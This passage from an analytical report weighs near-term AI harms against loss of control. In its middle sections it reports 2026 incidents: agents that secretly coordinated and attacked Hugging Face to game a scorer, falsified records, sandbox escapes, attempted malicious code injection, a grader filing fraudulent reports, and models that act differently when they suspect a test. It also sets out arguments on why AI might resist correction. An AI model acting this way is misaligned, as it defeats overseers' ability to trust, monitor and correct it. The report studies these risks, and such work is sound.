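| 2.1 million minors | 1,890,000 | 210,000 |
| 18.9 million adults | 945,000 | 17,955,000 |

A third of the people who lost access would be adults, and 210,000 children would keep it. A stricter system would miss fewer children but flag more adults, who might then have to upload an identity document to talk about something private. Some of the excluded teenagers would also move to another chatbot, possibly one with fewer safeguards, so a fall in the number of minors on one platform wouldn't show that minors were safer.

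The evidence that developers can change how a model replies, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, is stronger than the evidence that such changes make users less dependent. Safeguards that restrict or withdraw a companion may also distress users, as the forum study by Do and colleagues suggests.

Researchers could miss the effects of the new state laws if they compared teenagers in states that acted early with those in states that acted late. If a company makes the same changes for all its American users, teenagers in both groups of states will get the same safeguards, and researchers would find no difference even if the law worked. A company could learn more by introducing a safeguard to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else, provided that it wasn't withholding a protection already known to save lives. Break reminders would be a reasonable place to start. The company could then compare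 how the two groups slept, how often they saw friends and whether they had moved their conversations to a competitor.

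## How the evidence for loss of control compares

The lawsuits over chatbots concern what software wrote to people who had chosen to use it. In an active loss of control, by contrast, an AI system would act against people's instructions and keep going when they tried to stop it. Researchers cannot measure how likely that is with surveys, payroll data or randomised trials. The evidence comes instead from theory, from tests of models and, since the summer of 2026, from incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) acted against real organisations.

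### Why a capable system might resist correction

Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse and its only aim is to ship as many parcels as possible. If the owners switch it off or change its aim, fewer parcels will go out, so a system that can predict this has a reason to stop them. The same is true of almost any other aim. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that very capable systems with the wrong aims would therefore tend to gather resources and resist correction. Critics mainly reply that this argument assumes a system that pursues one outcome indefinitely, whatever the consequences. Current models mostly do tasks that end, and developers can train them to stop when someone tells them to. The two sides largely disagree about whether such training will still work when obeying means failing at the task. Neither side can work out the probability of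 losing control from the argument alone, so much depends on how models behave in practice.

### Models that suspect a test

At the end of 2025, test results were fairly reassuring. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that models could deliberately underperform when told to. The institute had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, or that they tried to copy themselves.

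In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of its Claude Mythos 5 model as "very low". Alignment risk is the risk of harm from a model that doesn't act as intended. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again described the high-stakes risks from misalignment as low, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory. These ratings are judgements by the company that sells the models, not measured frequencies.

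Meanwhile, the models' test scores improved. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was less likely to leave its sandbox, the closed-off computer system in which developers test it.

Some of that improvement could be due to the model recognising tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own audit, awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

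A simple calculation shows why this matters. Assume the worst case, in which a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Then:

misbehaviour when unsuspecting = measured misbehaviour ÷ share of tests the model doesn't suspect

Suppose such a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of all its tests. If it suspects 43 per cent of them, it misbehaves in about 5 per cent of the rest. If it suspects 96 per cent, it misbehaves in 75 per cent of the rest. A real model's rate when it suspects nothing is very unlikely to be that far above its test score, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. But a low score becomes weaker evidence of safety as more models suspect they are being tested.

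There is some direct evidence that suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, on a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when its instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used one artificial task. Even without the warning, the newer model cheated less than the older one, so some of the improvement may be real.

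Developers also try to catch misbehaviour while agents are working, often by having a second model review what the first one does. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted more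 than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

The agents were apparently trying to pass their test. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the correct answers, but they expected an automatic scorer to disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

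This supports part of the theory. An ordinary aim led agents to seek information and access that nobody had given them, and some risked failing their own tasks to help other agents. It is much weaker evidence that agents would resist human correction. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, but the examples the investigators saw were small and easy to notice. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

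The investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In one case, an AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. OpenAI had deactivated the model responsible for most of the activity, so the investigators couldn't test it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, so one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the investigation shouldn't be called independent. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

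They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. So the full extent of the misbehaviour is less certain than the detailed account of that week might suggest.

### An incident in a British test

The UK institute found a similar problem in its own testing that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

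Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, with a range of about 11 to 35 per cent from sampling error alone. That rate is not a valid estimate for ordinary use, because the institute had asked the model to hack a simulated network, connected it to the internet and tested it without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated copies of the original task. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but gave bad reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

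A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore distort results in either direction. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 may have been more willing to attack because it mistook real people for part of a test. Testers can't correct for this by assuming that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test.

### OpenAI's published cases

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began publishing reports of other misbehaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy, in September. By 16 October there were 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

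In June, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the model went ahead. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found.

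The model that graded the hospital task didn't consistently mark the unauthorised access as a problem. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, as saying that when a grader misses cheating, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to cheat again. In theory, training on approval produces flattery in a similar way, since in both cases developers reward something that only looks like good work.

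ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a less alarming explanation from the companies, which put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. An earlier case fits this explanation. UK AISI reports that when it accidentally set a model an impossible task, the model tried to get into the institute's own testing systems and set off a security alert. Testers can fix faulty tasks and disconnect agents from the internet, and OpenAI reports that it has blocked live internet access during training and evaluation. These fixes would not help ordinary customers, who sometimes set impossible tasks too and often need an agent that can go online.

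Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from these reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. The count depends on what each company found and chose to publish, so Anthropic's agents may not have behaved any worse. OpenAI took months to discover three of the four cases it added in October. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also kept quiet for weeks about agents using a public website as a message board.

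### What the incidents add to the February assessment

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems weren't yet good enough at long plans, evading oversight and resisting countermeasures to cause a severe loss of control. Incidents since then provide more evidence about some of these abilities than others.

The evidence on long plans has changed most. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents kept joint projects going for days, and one agent gave others hundreds of assignments. The evidence on oversight is mixed. OpenAI took months to notice some cases, but its monitoring didn't yet cover all training and testing, so agents could go unnoticed without hiding anything.

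There is little evidence that agents can resist countermeasures. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, and OpenAI was able to deactivate the main model. But the investigators didn't examine what agents did as their runs were ending, when an attempt to avoid shutdown might have been easiest to see.

The February judgement about severe loss of control still looks right, but it is less reassuring than it was. One of the investigators called the Hugging Face case "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and suggested that it might be the last. It would be more likely to be the last if later models became better at hiding such behaviour. Weaker monitoring makes this possible but doesn't show that it will happen.

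### The four risks side by side

The comparison below treats loss of control mainly in its active form.

| | Overreliance | Emotional dependence | Labour displacement | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Users, and the patients or clients who rely on them | A minority of users, and their families | So far, mainly young people seeking office jobs | Potentially everyone, including people who never use AI |
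| How soon it shows | At once if someone checks, but years for lost skills | Weeks or months | Months or years | Days or months for incidents, but perhaps too late for a catastrophe |
| Worst plausible outcome | Deaths from bad advice, or professions that can no longer catch AI errors | Suicide or lasting isolation | Mass long-term unemployment | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Can people reverse it? | Usually, but not a death | Often, but not a death | Partly, since lost early careers are hard to make up | Incidents so far, mostly; a severe loss, barely or not at all |
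| Does it need an AI acting against instructions? | No | No | No | Yes in the active form, no in the passive form |
| Strongest evidence | Randomised experiments | Randomised trials for averages, case reports for severe harm | Payroll records | Investigated incidents and tests of models |

An AI system that followed every instruction could still put translators out of work, and a more reliable system might replace more of them. Research that makes models obedient is therefore no substitute for employment policy.

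The risks also differ in what their strongest evidence shows. Payroll records show a gap in young people's employment, though its cause is partly disputed. There is no doubt that AI agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, but it is uncertain whether such behaviour could ever lead to a disaster that people couldn't stop.

### Measuring an average and estimating a catastrophe

Researchers can measure average effects for the three near-term harms because the outcomes are common and people differ in their exposure. They have found that wrong advice lowers accuracy, that a warmer chatbot barely changes average wellbeing over a month, and that young people's employment has fallen behind in exposed occupations. When a result is uncertain, researchers can repeat the study with more people.

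A global catastrophe can't be studied this way. There is only one world, and no past cases from which to calculate a base rate, meaning how often something normally happens. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, no AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. If the yearly chance were *p* and never changed, the probability of four such years would be:

(1 − *p*)⁴

If the risk of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 53 per cent. Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only a very high yearly risk. They are even less informative about the next four years, because the agents of 2026 can do far more than the chatbots of 2022.

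Engineers who have to estimate the risk of a rare disaster often break it into steps. For loss of control, a rough version is:

yearly chance of catastrophe = chance that agents seriously misbehave × chance that people then fail to stop them × chance that this failure becomes catastrophic

The incidents of 2026 are evidence about the first step, serious misbehaviour by AI. Suppose such misbehaviour is now certain every year, and a tenth of failures to stop it would kill everyone. The yearly chance of extinction is then 1 in 10,000 if people fail to stop it one time in 1,000, and 1 in 10 million if they fail one time in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 800,000 deaths a year in the first case and 800 in the second. The lower figure is about the number of extra deaths there would be each year if ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 per cent.

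No existing evidence shows which of those failure rates is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too high or too low. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the risk as zero because there is no base rate, or as likely because the possible disaster is so large.

Precise measurement doesn't settle which risk matters more either. An average can hide severe harm to a few people, and a small average effect can add up across hundreds of millions of people. Even someone who knew all the probabilities would still have to decide how many lost careers or lonely years count as much as a death.

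## Whether these harms lead to loss of control, and which should come first

People could lose control of the future without any AI system attacking a company or resisting shutdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which each system does roughly what its owner asks, yet people end up with little influence over the economy, culture or the state. Its argument begins with labour displacement, so if it is right, this near-term harm is also an early stage of losing control.

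### From lost jobs to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues think large institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately influence them, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people, since a shop needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A company that ignores what people want will struggle to find buyers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour.

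AI could end this dependence. Once it does most work better and more cheaply, employers who keep their staff lose business to those who don't. As households earn a smaller share of the country's income, companies have less reason to make products for them. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so they lose a financial reason to keep citizens educated and healthy. If AI also does the policing, a government no longer has to worry that officers will refuse an order. People also get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI, which gives it more influence over what they believe. Each loss makes the others harder to prevent, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

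People might even become richer along the way. Suppose a country's output triples from £100 billion to £300 billion while labour's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Workers' income still rises from £60 billion to £90 billion. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also models a path from displaced labour to people being unable to pay for basic needs.

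Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay every citizen an income, would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

### Which steps have evidence

The first step of the argument has some support. Payroll records show young people falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, though the cause is partly disputed, and total employment at the same firms grew. But the argument also requires AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, including the new tasks that have kept people in work after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that people and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it does. Researchers could test that now by checking, for example, whether enrolment in accountancy courses falls faster than accountancy jobs.

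The claim that governments neglect people they don't need has historical support. Political scientists have long argued that states funded by oil revenue answer less to their citizens than states funded by taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive if they are in place before a government stops needing its people.

Kulveit and colleagues support the claim that losses spread from one area to another mostly with examples, such as the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising. But this example also supports their critics, because many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. The new state laws on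 chatbots fit this objection. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If resistance depends on people being needed, its success today is weak evidence that it would succeed after AI had replaced them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians ask AI what laws to pass and how to write them. Taking such advice does not by itself disempower anyone. If a minister introduces a bill drafted by AI and loses her seat because voters hate it, they have still held her accountable.

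The influence that workers lose could pass to the people who own AI companies. An expert essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* describes an "intelligence curse", in which elites no longer need most people's work or consent. That would be a grave loss for most people, but other people would still be in charge. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners also handed over their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will force them to, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, though this is conjecture.

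If people lost influence to AI, the loss might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates losing influence from losing any realistic way to regain it, and notes that dependence on AI need not lead to either. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, but if there were a 20 per cent chance of losing influence, and then a 10 per cent chance of being unable to regain it, the chance of permanent disempowerment would be 2 per cent. Many countries have recovered from dictatorship, but those dictators needed human soldiers and workers, so recovery may be harder if AI can do those jobs.

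### Slow damage followed by collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the decisive kind, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The paper's example is set in 2040, when faked videos have ruined public debate, criminals hack household devices, governments spy on everyone and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

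Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in collapse, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with a booming economy that people no longer direct. Studies of overreliance, emotional dependence and job loss can test only part of Kasirzadeh's scenario, because much of the damage in it comes from surveillance, cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Her theory also needs evidence that the harms make one another worse. For instance, researchers could check whether towns that have lost many jobs to automation take longer to recover from a cyberattack than similar towns that haven't.

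Sharma and colleagues describe how losses might accumulate in one person's life. Someone who leaves a partner because a chatbot confirmed a false suspicion makes their next decision in circumstances created by that mistake. After years of this, their life may no longer reflect their values. The same could happen at work. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but the people on those teams approve text that doesn't express their own judgement, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting what anyone thinks.

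Sharma and colleagues can't test this with their data, because they studied conversations one at a time. They also don't count a lost skill as a loss of power unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

### How overreliance could weaken oversight

People supervise AI systems partly by reviewing and approving what the systems propose. As the incentive models predict, a clerk who approves 1,000 payments a day may well stop reading them if the AI agent that prepares them makes only one mistake every 100 days. This is tolerable if the mistakes are honest, because very few payments go wrong even if she checks none. But it is dangerous if the agent misbehaves deliberately, because greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make cheating rarer, and an agent that could tell when she had stopped reading could wait until then to cheat.

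The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants usually let an AI adviser they had learned to trust talk them out of a correct answer. Reviewers may also lack the skill to notice a problem, since the programmers who learned with AI did worst on questions about finding errors. These studies lasted hours at most and didn't involve supervising agents. A better experiment would have people oversee an agent for several weeks, with harmful actions planted near the end.

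Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines the loss of skill spreading until relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in institutions, which treat human judgement as slow and expensive, delegate more to AI and eventually have nobody able to challenge it. There is evidence that delegation can prevent learning, but none that it has left an institution unable to take back control.

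Competition could also weaken oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that check their AI closely to lose out to companies that don't. A law requiring such checks could prevent this by imposing the same cost on every company, as aviation rules do, but only in the countries that adopt it.

Emotional dependence may make a model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. User pressure brought the model back without any need for the model itself to resist shutdown. Sycophancy could contribute to this attachment, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the developer xAI measures it as one of the traits that might increase the risk of loss of control.

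### The case for putting present harms first

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, argues that society should first prevent suffering that it already knows existing technology can cause. The essay describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely, because such a system would face many physical limits and people would have many chances to intervene. A commentary in Undark suggests that AI companies may prefer warning of a hypothetical threat because it requires less sacrifice than repairing the damage they already do.

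An advantage of putting present harms first is that researchers can identify victims and test remedies. But these harms are not equally certain. Experiments have firmly established overreliance, whereas the average effect of companion chatbots on wellbeing appears to be very small, and researchers don't know what share of the missing entry-level jobs is due to AI. The suspected motives also don't explain every warning about loss of control. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 to give his warning.

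In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the narrower complaint that investigators of the Hugging Face attack who focus on the agents' behaviour may overlook the managers who decided how to run the test, and so help the company defend itself. Someone can accept this and still take loss of control seriously, since those decisions made the attack possible.

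### The case for putting loss of control first

People who prioritize loss of control mostly argue that it can't be reversed. Governments can retrain workers late or correct a bad chatbot law, but nobody can undo extinction. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against giving some risks less attention because they are labelled speculative, and for preparing before a danger is immediate. The incidents of 2026 strengthened this case. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, but Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

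However, the good done by extra spending depends on how much it lowers the risk, as well as on the size of the disaster. If £1 million of safety research lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, it would save 80 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. If it lowered the chance by one in 10 billion, it would save fewer than one life on average, and a good crisis service might save more. People who also count future generations would get much larger numbers in both cases. The two sides therefore disagree about what safety research can achieve as well as about how likely the disaster is.

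### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They reject the choice between seeing AI as a minor nuisance and seeing it as a superintelligence. A new model affects the economy only after companies have built products with it and other organisations have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI. They recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

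The absence of economy-wide job losses fits their prediction so far. *AI is not normal technology*, which criticises their view, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. Their confidence in human control is harder to reconcile with the experiments on overreliance. If more jobs consist of supervising AI, more of the economy will depend on supervision, which people do badly when the AI is usually right.

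Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption offers little protection against criminals either, because criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they discuss the incidents at length and place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

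In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the three call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They say institutions need serious reform, and they treat alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) as only one of many defences. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected papers written by leading AI agents. This matters because Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

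### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many who put present harms first believe that warnings about extinction draw attention away from those harms. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, as they have about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.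 Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The experiments show that one worry doesn't simply replace another in people's minds, but they didn't test newsrooms or parliaments, where time spent on one subject is unavailable for another. Recent American legislation and litigation offer some evidence against the distraction theory in institutions too. Most of the state chatbot bills of 2026 concerned emotional harms, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims in October, just after the month Sinha describes. But nobody knows how many more laws there would have been without talk of extinction.

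### What experts and the public worry about

Surveys of experts don't produce a simple ranking either. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. Yet 86 per cent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent said the same of worsening inequality. A researcher can consistently give both answers if they think false information is nearly certain and extinction is unlikely but far worse.

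Pew's 2024 surveys of the US public and AI experts cover two of the near-term harms more directly:

| Very or extremely concerned about | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI leading to job losses | 56% | 25% |
| AI leading to less connection between people | 57% | 37% |

The experts may know more about what AI can do, but they also have unusually good job prospects and aren't necessarily experts on loneliness. Both surveys predate the agent incidents of 2026 and most of the evidence on entry-level hiring, so opinions may have changed.

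### Where remedies overlap and where they compete

Some people reject the ranking because the same measures can reduce both kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile the two camps, and according to Noema's essay, work on present harms also reduces long-term danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that they and their opponents both support.

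| Measure | Near-term harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors for human reviewers to find | Reduces overreliance if people keep checking | Helps reviewers catch misbehaving agents |
| Train models not to flatter | Fewer false beliefs, perhaps less dependence | Helps if models also report their own failures honestly |
| Require audits and incident reports | Reveals harms that companies might hide | Reveals misbehaviour during testing |
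| Pay firms to take on beginners | Reduces displacement | Preserves some people who can supervise AI |
| Restrict the release of powerful models | May slow displacement | Buys time, but doesn't stop accidents during testing |

Restricting model releases causes the sharpest conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to work, and would deny useful tools to hospitals and schools that need to defend themselves. They also object that such rules burden companies for crimes that other people commit, but this objection is much weaker when a company's own AI agents carry out the attack.

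Making models more obedient also conflicts with protecting jobs, because an employer who trusts an AI system has less reason to keep a person working alongside it. Payments to displaced workers would relieve hardship but could increase the dependence on government that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Sperling's plan for publicly funded jobs would give people work as well as income, although the government would still control the money.

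Both kinds of research also need people who can test AI systems, and there are few of them. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the four-week companionship trial and also tests whether agents break out of their sandboxes. Its staff can share methods and access to models across both kinds of work, but they have to divide their time between them.
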